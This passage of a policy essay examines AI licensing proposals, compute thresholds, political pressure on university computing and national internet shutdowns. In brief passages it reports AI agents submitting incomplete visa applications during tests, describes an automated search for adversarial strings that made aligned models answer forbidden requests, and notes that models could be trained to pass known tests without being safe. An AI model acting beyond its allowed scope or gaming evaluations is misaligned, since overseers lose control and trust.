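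| Approval before training | Wait before starting the run | The model's creation | Belfield's later stages |

Registration and reporting requirements do not block any activity, but a ruler can use them to identify which developers to pressure. A developer that cannot get approval to release a model may still be able to use it in-house, while one that cannot get approval to train has only idle chips. A wrongful refusal to approve training is hard to prove because nobody can find out what the model would have done.

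Belfield would enforce the rules by preventing companies that refused oversight from accumulating the chips needed for a frontier training run. A company that lost its license would then also lose its compute.

### How a compute threshold works

Most proposals cover only models whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. It would be more direct to regulate dangerous abilities, but as Belfield points out, officials often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. The developer can estimate the operations in advance. For a standard model the total is roughly

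*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports, but above 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk". If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a developer needs about 32,000 of them to reach 10²⁶ in 90 days, so a threshold at that level exempts nearly every university and newspaper.

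A threshold based on training operations also goes out of date. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029 and could fall outside the rule. The threshold also ignores the computing power that a finished model uses when it reasons at length before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models. Such a rule would stay current longer, but officials could more easily write a definition of "large developer" that fits one company they dislike.

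### The proposals of 2023 and the case for them

OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. In July, Anderljung and colleagues doubted in a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, that voluntary certification would be enough. They suggested that governments might license the release of frontier models and potentially their development, but warned against overregulation. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, proposed an independent body to license and audit developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

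Congress passed none of this. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but only Congress could put it into effect.

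The best argument for a license is that some harms can't be repaired. A court can fine a company whose model helped someone spread a deadly virus, but the fine would not save the victims, and few companies could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Once other people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall it. A developer that stops to test its model also loses ground to rivals that carry on.

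Even a check before release may come too late. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, Anthropic's agents (AI systems that act without constant supervision) submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during tests between May and August 2026. The applications did little harm, but a more dangerous model could act on the outside world while its developer was still testing it. This risk is the main reason to want approval before training as well. The burden would fall on few companies, since Belfield expects only a handful to be capable of frontier training runs, once or twice a year.

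### Capture and concentrated power

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, objected that under the white paper's proposals very few people would have the full version of a powerful model, and they would have far more power than anyone who could only use a restricted service. He thinks society could not sustain such a gap if AI became enormously powerful. He also pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

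Supporters can reply that cost already keeps nearly everyone out of frontier training, so a license would exclude few additional people. That is a fair point about training, but a licensor could also forbid developers to publish model weights, and most people who hold the full version of a strong model got it by downloading published weights.

Capture by the industry is harder to rule out. Large companies can afford lawyers and testing that newcomers can't, and they employ many of the experts who would write the tests. A high threshold exempts small developers from licensing only until they try to compete at the frontier.

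### How two broadcasters lost their licenses

Governments have licensed broadcasting for much longer than AI, and have used licensing against critics. Klubradio, a Hungarian talk station, often criticized Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government. Its seven-year license for a Budapest frequency was due to expire in February 2021. Five months earlier, the Media Council, whose members were all chosen by Orbán's party, refused to renew it. Hungary's media law barred renewal for stations that had repeatedly broken the rules, and Klubradio had twice filed reports late on matters such as how much Hungarian music it played.

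A Budapest court upheld the refusal on February 9, and the station lost its frequency five days later. Hungary's supreme court also upheld it that June. Klubradio had also applied for the frequency in a new tender, but the council rejected its application over its program plan and finances. The European Commission considered the refusal disproportionate and discriminatory, and took Hungary to the European Union's Court of Justice in 2022. By then Klubradio had been broadcasting only online for more than a year.

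RCTV, Venezuela's oldest private television channel, fiercely criticized President Hugo Chávez, who accused it of supporting the failed coup of April 2002. Prosecutors could have tried to prove that accusation in court. Instead, Chávez announced in December 2006 that RCTV's concession would not continue beyond May 27, 2007. The government said that the 20-year concession carried no right to renewal and that it wanted the frequency for a public channel. But it renewed the concession of Venevisión, a rival that had become less critical and whose term ended on the same day.

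Venezuela's refusal to renew RCTV's license led to the seizure of the channel's equipment. Two days before the license expired, the country's supreme court assigned RCTV's transmitters and antennas to the new public broadcaster. In 2015 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in *Granier v. Venezuela* that the government's real purpose in refusing the license had been to silence a critical channel. It ordered Venezuela to restore the frequency, but the country's supreme court declared the ruling unenforceable.

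Both licenses had an end date and neither station had an automatic right to renewal, so neither government had to prove that the station had done serious harm. In Hungary, two late reports were enough to justify refusing renewal. National courts accepted that officials could refuse, and the international court that examined Venezuela's motive ruled eight years after RCTV lost its frequency.

An AI license could give officials many more such opportunities, because a developer might need approval for every new model, while these broadcasters needed renewal only after seven or 20 years. But officials would have a weaker excuse for choosing among applicants, since one company's model doesn't prevent another's from running the way a station prevents others in the same place from using its frequency.

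### China's filing system

China already applies political tests to some AI services before they can launch. Rules that took effect on August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, regulators examine the model, and a company can't launch its service until they accept the filing.

A technical standard from February 2024 set numerical thresholds for complying with the political rules. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of permitted ones.

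The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A government can evidently run an approval system for hundreds of models, and Chinese developers have continued to produce strong ones. But some of the criteria measure political obedience, so the system isn't neutral even though its criteria are precise. The rules exempt research and internal use, so they control what the public can ask a model but not what a company can train.

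### The United States in 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a formally voluntary review of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom developers and officials select together. The order sets no limit on how long the public must then wait for access.

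Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used such a power ten days later in its export directive against Anthropic. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on section 3(c) to sue officials who treated the voluntary process as compulsory.

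Officials completed the framework in early August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law.

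OpenAI had gone through an improvised version of licensing in June, when two White House offices asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch and quoted a source who attributed it to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The limited release began on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

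OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The general release followed on July 9, after more government testing. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given a "green light", but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI and now a critic, thinks the United States has an informal licensing regime. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay for the think tank FAI, he argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to pass. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reached nearly the opposite conclusion when the order appeared, reading it as a sign of little appetite for regulation.

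Ball's description fits the events of June better. OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government forced two of Anthropic's models offline, so it had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. But a sincere safety review of a model with strong hacking abilities might also have taken 13 days, and nothing public suggests that officials used the delay to get political favors from OpenAI. There is strong evidence that officials have an informal power to hold back models but much weaker evidence that they have abused it, and secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

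On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the companies agreed to have internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise the whole process. The accord is voluntary, though its text suggests that turning these steps into law may later make sense.

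Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to recommend policy within 120 days. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the adoption of the group's charter on October 15, which puts the deadline in the first half of February 2027. The group discussed no new rules at its first meeting, but its chair, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory incident reports. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic while negotiating with the company, will build the reporting system. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon might therefore have to report incidents through a system built by its opponent.

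Congress is considering compulsory measures too. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and obey emergency orders. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill covers systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

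| Measure | Voluntary? | Status in late November 2026 | Who could formally stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and framework | Yes, on paper | Framework complete but unpublished | Nobody |
| September accord | Yes | Signed | The company |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advisory so far | Recommendations due in February 2027 | Nobody |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill | No | Not law | Department of Energy |
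| FRONTIER Act | No | Not law | Commerce secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Not law | Homeland Security secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Draft | Federal judge |

### Limits on gatekeeping and what they cost

Lawmakers could make a license much harder to use against critics, but every limit on officials would also let some dangerous models through. Published technical criteria would prevent the uncertainty that Ball describes, because a developer could test its own model and prove that it passed. But the developer could also train the model to pass the known tests without making it safe, and foreign spies would learn which hacking abilities worry the government. A regulator could publish the threshold and the method but keep the test questions secret, though outsiders would then have to trust its scoring.

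A deadline with default approval would reverse RCTV's situation, in which the channel went off the air unless the government acted. Officials would have to refuse openly and before the deadline. But an understaffed office might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time, and a ruler who wanted that result for a friendly company could cut the office's funding. A court could allow one extension for a model that showed specific signs of danger. Reviews longer than a few months would probably add little safety, because by then people might be able to download a comparable open-weight model.

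The licensor should also be independent of the ruler. Klubradio's case shows that formal independence is not enough, since members of Hungary's Media Council served nine-year terms but one party had chosen them all. Staggered terms and appointments by several parties would help. But such a body may deadlock in an emergency and may lack a security agency's classified intelligence. Licensing private assessors, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, spreads the decisions among more people, but assessors who depend on developers for work have a reason to be lenient.

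Requiring written reasons and quick court review would make it harder for officials to reject a critic over a late form while approving a friend who had done the same. The court would need power to compare cases and examine motive, which the Hungarian and Venezuelan courts did not use to protect the stations. But litigation takes time, and judges may overrule a correct warning that they don't understand. Officials need some power to act before a court rules, because a model that is already attacking hospitals can't be left running for weeks. An emergency order that expired after a few days without a judge's approval would still let them act quickly, although a shutdown of even a few days could matter just before a vote.

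Finally, the law should bar licensing officials from considering the viewpoints a model expresses. Officials could test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, but not whether it criticizes the president or praises socialism. They would have to approve some models that are very good at political persuasion, including ones that foreign governments or domestic extremists could use to manipulate voters. The government could still punish fraud and impersonation afterward, but an election might be over by then.

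## Universities and public research computing under political pressure

The compute thresholds in most licensing proposals would exempt nearly every university, but a government that pays for a university's computing can restrict it without a licensing law, by canceling a grant or handing the machines to another operator. Some governments have gone further and seized whole campuses.

### Where academic compute comes from

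Researchers have the most control over a campus cluster, because the university owns the machines and employs the engineers who run them. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has 384 H100s and 144 older A100 chips. Its cluster depends less on the federal government than most do, because the institute began with a $500 million pledge from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's founder and his wife. At most American universities, federal research grants cover part of a cluster's cost, through fees for computing time or the overhead that agencies add to each grant.

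National supercomputers are much larger, but governments pay for them, and expert panels usually award projects computing time for about a year. A hostile funder could exclude a project by declining to renew its time.

The US National AI Research Resource mostly provides time on machines owned by others. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American science, has led it as a pilot since January 2024, using government supercomputers and company donations. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credit, which would rent about 760 H100 chips for a year at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. Microsoft could decline to give more once that credit runs out.

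| Source | Example | Approximate size in H100 units | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus cluster | Kempner Institute, Harvard | 430 | The university, or donors and grant agencies over time |
| National supercomputer | Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,400 | The British government |
| Shared European supercomputer | JUPITER, Jülich | 24,000 | EuroHPC and its German partners |
| Public allocation | National AI Research Resource pilot | Varies | NSF and each contributor |
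| Donated credit | Microsoft's gift to the pilot | 760 for one year | Microsoft |

Even JUPITER has less than a twentieth of the compute that xAI owned at the end of 2025, and xAI was the smallest of the seven big American owners. Most academics have far less. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), and only about a tenth of the researchers had access to H100s.

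### The plan to break up an atmospheric research center

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, and two months later the National Science Foundation (NSF) moved to take away its supercomputers. NSF founded the center in 1960, and a nonprofit consortium of 129 universities, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), has always run it. The center's main machines, in Cheyenne, Wyoming, include Derecho, a supercomputer for weather and climate models, and Casper, a smaller cluster for AI and data analysis. In a single year 3,752 researchers used the site, according to the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*.

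The site has a tiny amount of AI compute. *Climate supercomputer is getting new bosses. It's not clear who* (Niiler, 2026) reported that Derecho has 328 Nvidia chips. They are A100s, each equivalent to about a third of an H100, so together they equal roughly 100 H100s. The government wanted to move Derecho for reasons that had little to do with AI, but the method would work just as well on a university's AI cluster.

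In November 2025 the White House budget office drafted the plan to break up the center. The office's director, Russell Vought, announced the breakup on X on December 16, calling the center one of the country's "largest sources of climate alarmism", according to Colorado Public Radio's *As the Trump administration targets NCAR, scientists rally to defend the 'mothership'* (2026). On January 23 NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* asked scientists for ideas about restructuring the center and, among other things, whether it duplicated work done elsewhere. Replies were due by March 13. On February 12, a month before the deadline, NSF told the center that it had decided to transfer the Wyoming site to another operator. When UCAR's leaders asked why, an NSF official replied, "Because NSF has said so."

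NSF intended to give the site to the University of Wyoming, which already helped to manage it. The university later confirmed the offer and filed a brief opposing UCAR's request for an injunction. A transfer to an experienced partner might have left most researchers' access intact, and NSF told the center to agree with the new operator on a plan for the center's own access. But Freedman (2026) noted in *Trump admin is pulling supercomputers out of key weather and climate research* that NSF, in its request for ideas, supported the center's weather programs but did not say its climate research would continue.

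Colorado officials suspected that the motive was instead Trump's quarrel with the state's governor, Jared Polis. Trump wanted Polis to free Tina Peters, a former county clerk serving nine years for her part in tampering with voting equipment after the 2020 election, and called him "weak and pathetic" the day before Vought's announcement. That week the federal government also canceled transportation money for Colorado and refused it disaster relief, and a senior White House official said the state's people would be better served by a governor who wanted to work with the president. The budget office had drafted its plan almost a month before Trump's remark, so hostility to climate research may well explain the idea, but the quarrel with Polis better explains the timing.

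Many scientists objected. NSF received about 2,500 responses to its request and, by its own account, had not yet considered them when it defended the transfer in court. Zhang (2026), in *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*, counted 56 letters that a group of scientists published on behalf of hundreds of colleagues, many of them opposed to the breakup. In Congress, a Colorado representative proposed an amendment to keep the center running, but the House Rules Committee voted it down, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Colorado's two senators held up a deal on five spending bills to demand full funding.

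UCAR sued on March 16. It described itself and the center as "collateral damage" in a campaign of retribution against Colorado, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation*. On June 1 Judge R. Brooke Jackson barred NSF from taking any part of the Wyoming site away from UCAR while the case continues. He found that NSF had probably broken administrative law because it gave no reason for the transfer and ignored the consultation it had started. Peters, whose sentence Polis had commuted, was released earlier the same day, though nothing suggests that the two events were connected.

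UCAR holds the title to the Wyoming site, but its agreements let NSF direct it to transfer ownership. NSF's *Transitioning NCAR-Wyoming Supercomputing Center operations* presents the change of operator as consistent with those agreements. UCAR therefore had little independent compute even though it owned the machines, because it could keep them only as long as its funder agreed or a court blocked the transfer. Jackson's ruling also leaves NSF a way to try again, because an agency that loses for failing to explain its decision can write an explanation, consider the comments and reach the same decision.

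The threat led some staff to leave, even though the machines never moved. Between December and April, UCAR lost eight employees from the laboratory that works directly with the supercomputers, and at least half of them blamed the uncertainty. Another sixteen left other laboratories. UCAR estimated that each vacancy would take six months to three years to fill. NSF had also forbidden the center and UCAR to comment publicly on the restructuring without its approval, which made it harder for them to reassure staff or rally support.

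The center was still using the machines in the fall. In September NCAR (2026) invited its scientists to apply for up to 250,000 hours of chip time on Derecho, enough to keep about 29 of its 328 Nvidia chips busy for a year. The rest of the breakup remains in dispute. On August 20 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued over the closure of the center's Boulder headquarters and the loss of its climate research, according to Clark's (2026) *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*. Congress could also leave the center short of money without transferring any part of it. A House spending bill for 2027 would cut NSF's budget by $1.75 billion, to $7.0 billion, according to the University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available*.

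### Frozen research grants

The administration used money more directly against Harvard. In April 2025 the university rejected demands that included changes to its governance and an outside audit of the viewpoints of its students and staff. Within hours, officials froze $2.2 billion in grants. Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in September 2025 that the freeze violated Harvard's right to free speech, and the government appealed. According to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026), a federal appeals court heard the case in November 2026. Columbia University, which lost $400 million in grants in March 2025, settled instead, agreeing to pay $221 million and accept an outside monitor, and got most of its grants back.

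Federal officials chose which University of California grants to cut by searching applications for disfavored words, including "diversity" and "climate change," according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The university's lawyers put its losses at more than $324 million in the first half of 2025. Six researchers sued, and Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled for Anthropic, ordered several agencies to restore the money. An appeals court agreed that the cuts probably discriminated by viewpoint. The government argued that it may promote the views it favors when it pays for research, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants*. The appeals court answered that the government can decline to fund a program but can't remove particular people from an existing one because of their opinions. The Supreme Court left that ruling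 in place on November 16, 2026. Two agencies still had $59 million in grants at stake, and a third had already agreed to restore $19 million, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts*.

These rulings concern grants as a whole, and there is little public information about how the cuts affected computing budgets. A freeze would probably affect a cluster gradually. The university would keep the chips running by paying for power and salaries but put off buying new ones, and the cluster would be out of date within a few years. A university can delay that with its own money, as Harvard did when it set aside $250 million for research that had lost federal support, but a poorer one might have to turn its machines off.

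The available remedy also depends on the kind of lawsuit. According to Legal 500, researchers who can show viewpoint discrimination may sue in an ordinary federal court, while other complaints about canceled grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to resume a grant, and a university could win there years after its engineers had left.

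### Hungary, Nicaragua and Turkey

Hungary's government took control of research institutes without closing them. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences, a self-governing body of scholars, ran 15 research centers and institutes with about 5,000 employees. In 2018 the government moved most of the academy's research budget to a ministry, and in July 2019 parliament transferred the institutes to a new state network. The network had a 13-member governing board. The minister and the academy each nominated six members and agreed on the chair, and the prime minister appointed them all. The government wanted research to serve the economy better, a common aim, but it could have changed how it awarded grants without taking the institutes from the academy.

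The academy kept title to the buildings but had to let the new network use them for free. The equipment and staff stayed where they were. A research cloud that two of the institutes had opened in 2016 was renamed from MTA Cloud to ELKH Cloud, replacing the academy's Hungarian initials with the network's. The network later added more AI chips to it. Scientists probably got a better machine, but the academy could no longer protect a project on it that the government disliked.

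In Nicaragua, President Daniel Ortega's government confiscated the Central American University, a Jesuit institution in Managua whose students had joined mass protests against him in 2018. On August 15, 2023, a court called the university a center of terrorism and ordered its land, buildings, equipment and bank accounts transferred to the state. Classes stopped the next day. The government soon opened a state university on the campus and named it after a Sandinista student leader. The state also took the university's history institute, which held one of the country's most important archives.

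Student records are valuable to a government looking for protesters. When Nicaragua's legislature closed several other private universities in 2022, it ordered them to give their enrollment and grade databases to the state council that oversees higher education. A seized AI cluster would hold more revealing data, including each user's files and a log of what they ran.

On July 23, 2016, eight days after a failed coup, Turkey's government issued an emergency decree that closed 15 private universities with about 65,000 students. It accused them of links to Fethullah Gülen, the cleric it blamed for the coup. The plotters had killed more than 200 people, so the danger was real, but no court had examined the evidence against each university. The decree transferred the universities' buildings, equipment, money and documents to the state without compensation. Public universities took in the students,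 and some took over the campuses. Gediz University's campus near İzmir, for example, now belongs to a state university founded a few weeks after the decree.

### Which measures leave the machines running

| Instrument | What happens to the machines | Who decides what runs on them | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | They run until money or parts run out | The university | Harvard, University of California |
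| Transfer of governance | They keep running | The new operator or board | Hungary, NCAR (blocked) |
| Confiscation | They may stop, then restart | The state | Nicaragua, Turkey |
| Conditions on use | They keep running | The university, within the funder's limits | Columbia, and the demands Harvard refused |

A transfer of governance ends a computing center's independence but leaves its machines running. Users may see the same login page and get help from the same engineers, so they have little reason to protest until the new operator rejects someone's project. Conditions on use can have much the same effect without replacing the managers. A university that has agreed not to study certain subjects, or fears losing its next grant, may turn projects down before any official asks. This kind of control takes little effort for a ruler to impose and is hard to prove in court.

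Confiscation does more damage at first, because staff leave and work stops, but outsiders can see it and object. A loss of funding shrinks a university's compute but leaves the university in charge of what remains. It can still lead to a loss of control, because a university short of money is more likely to accept conditions, as Columbia did.

### Whether academic compute is too small to matter

Academic compute is too small to train frontier models, so a ruler who seized every university cluster in the country would gain almost nothing for that purpose. The strongest public effort so far may be Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that Swiss universities released in September 2025. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips of a national supercomputer. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what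 Meta had used for Llama 3.1 more than a year earlier. JUPITER's 24,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about four months if nobody else used them, but the largest companies have probably already passed that level.

Auditing needs much less compute. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an automated search on small open-weight models for strings of characters that made them answer forbidden requests. Some of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems. A few university researchers had shown that the safety training of much larger companies was unreliable, and the companies could not stop them from publishing. But to find a loyalty hidden inside a closed model, outsiders would probably need its weights, and extra chips would not give them access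 to those.

Universities can also keep and run copies of open-weight models. At 18 H100s per copy, the Kempner Institute could hold 21 copies of Kimi K3. That wouldn't serve a whole country, but it would be enough to check what a government's chatbot tells people. Copies at many universities would also be useful if officials ordered companies to delete theirs.

Academic compute may matter most for training people to run clusters. A student who has kept a few hundred chips running can do the same for a newspaper or an opposition party. If only the ruler's engineers have that experience, chips that escape a seizure may sit idle. Skilled people, unlike data centers, can also leave the country. Turkey's decree of July 2016 made leaving harder by canceling the passports of people it dismissed from public service.

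## Internet shutdowns and China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Most people reach AI models over the internet, so a government can cut off their access by shutting down the network, without touching the data centers. China went further in 2021, when it ordered private owners across the country to switch off their bitcoin-mining computers. Neither that ban nor most internet shutdowns had anything to do with AI, but researchers have measured both unusually well.

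### How a government turns off a national network

In nearly every country, internet and mobile companies need a license, and the license or the telecommunications law usually requires them to follow security orders. A ministry can therefore shut down a network by ordering a handful of companies to have their engineers turn it off.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), each one announces to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbors pass the announcement on. If an operator withdraws its announcements, the rest of the world has no path to its customers. The operator can also keep announcing the addresses but discard the traffic at the border.

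| Method | What operators do | What usually keeps working | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of routes | Stop announcing their addresses | Little beyond local connections | Egypt, 2011 |
| Discarding traffic | Drop foreign traffic at the border | A domestic network, if there is one | Iran, 2026 |
| Suspension of mobile data | Switch off data at cell towers | Wired internet, phone calls | Russia, since 2025 |
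| Permitted list | Pass traffic only to approved sites | Approved sites | Moscow, March 2026 |

### Egypt, January 2011

Egypt's internet operators withdrew their routes late on January 27, 2011, the night before planned mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. About 2,500 of the 2,928 visible address blocks disappeared within 20 minutes, and only 176, or 6 percent, remained by 23:30 GMT, according to Lantern's summary of measurements by Dainotti and colleagues. Andree Toonk, founder of a BGP monitoring service, told IT World Canada that the operators needed only simple changes to the settings of their main routers.

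Vodafone confirmed that officials had told it to suspend service in parts of Egypt (CircleID, 2011). One provider, Noor, stayed online until January 31. Officials may have spared Noor at first because its customers included the stock exchange.

The routes came back on the morning of February 2, most of them within half an hour. The government never fully explained why. The night before, Mubarak had promised not to run for another term, and the army was urging protesters to go home, so officials may have thought the crisis was easing. The shutdown was also expensive. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more over five days, not counting lost business in tourism and call centers. Mubarak resigned on February 11.

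### Iran in 2026

Iran's government cut the country off from the internet twice in 2026, first from January 8 to 25 during mass protests and again after the United States and Israel attacked on February 28. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates the second shutdown from March 1 to May 26, or 86 days. Finance.ua reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours and called this shutdown the longest nationwide one in modern history.

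The state can do this easily because nearly all foreign traffic passes through two gateways, which *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) identifies as the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company and a research institute. During a shutdown in 2019, operators withdrew many of their routes, as Egyptian operators had. In 2026 they left 80 to 88 percent of Iran's address blocks announced while the gateway discarded the traffic, so the country still appeared to be online to anyone who monitored only the routes.

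In January, before the first shutdown, about 935,000 machines in Iran responded to scans from outside the country. By late March about 11,000 did, or roughly 1 percent. Most of the machines that stayed reachable through the Iranian gateway belonged to mobile operators, hosting companies and the state's main network. Some machines that appeared to survive the shutdown were never behind the gateway. ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, remained visible because outsiders reached it almost entirely through sites abroad.

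Universities seem to have lost their foreign connections. IPinfo, which sells data about internet addresses, lists academic institutions among the networks that stayed connected, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found no reachable machines at the University of Tehran or Sharif University on at least 12 of the 14 days they examined at the shutdown's lowest point. They traced most of the apparent university activity to a device at the gateway that sent false replies from unused addresses. Their explanation is more convincing because they tested the addresses directly and got replies even from addresses that can't belong to a machine.

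During the second shutdown, the government kept Iranians connected to one another through the National Information Network, a state-run domestic internet that carries banking, government services and approved sites. It even restored Google Search on the network. In January the authorities had rushed the shutdown and taken down this network too, according to *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, published by IODA, a project that monitors internet outages. On April 14, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), the government introduced "Internet Pro", which gives state bodies and approved businesses access to the global internet. People who depend on such a permit to earn a living have a strong reason not to criticize those who issue it.

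Everyone else paid high prices for limited access. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that data in Tehran at times cost about $7.50 per gigabyte, about 100 times the normal rate of $2.25 for 30 gigabytes. Iranians had also smuggled in tens of thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, by activists' estimates. The authorities jammed the signals in January and searched for the dishes, whose radio transmissions reveal their location.

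An administrative court suspended the government's decision to restore access, but connections returned anyway, which suggests that parts of the state disagreed. In the first days after access returned, connectivity reached 86 percent of its earlier level, but traffic reached only about 40 percent. A month later, users said that speeds had fallen further and that Instagram was hard to reach even through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides what a user is connecting to (Habibinia, 2026, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*).

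### Russia's regional shutdowns

Russia shuts down mobile data region by region and usually leaves wired connections running. The independent project Na Svyazi counted more than 11,900 outages in seven months, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Moscow residents turn to pagers, printed maps as Russia enforces internet 'whitelist'*. The same article gives 37,166 hours of outages for 2025. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the total must add together simultaneous outages in different places. A law now requires operators to suspend service whenever the FSB asks.

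Officials justify the shutdowns as a defense against Ukrainian drones, which can navigate or send back pictures over mobile networks. The threat is real, but many shutdowns happened in regions that no drone had attacked.

In March 2026 Moscow's mobile operators began letting users reach sites on an approved list during outages. The digital ministry compiles the list and has not published it in full, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Ruský režim zavádí "bílé seznamy", lidem neočekávaně vypadává internet*. It reportedly includes banks, taxis, state media, the messenger MAX and VKontakte, which state-linked owners now control. WhatsApp and Telegram were not on it. A member of parliament claimed the list would cover 99 percent of all sites.

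Some people learned to hide banned material on permitted sites. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that by August the ministry was acting against permitted sites that carried such material, including advertisements for VPNs. The outages also continued, and Pedler's *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026) reports that a VPN provider recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between September 15 and October 20. The provider also saw operators in several regions go down simultaneously, which it took as a sign of growing central control. The provider sells a way around these blocks, so it has an interest in describing them as severe.

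### How many shutdowns there are

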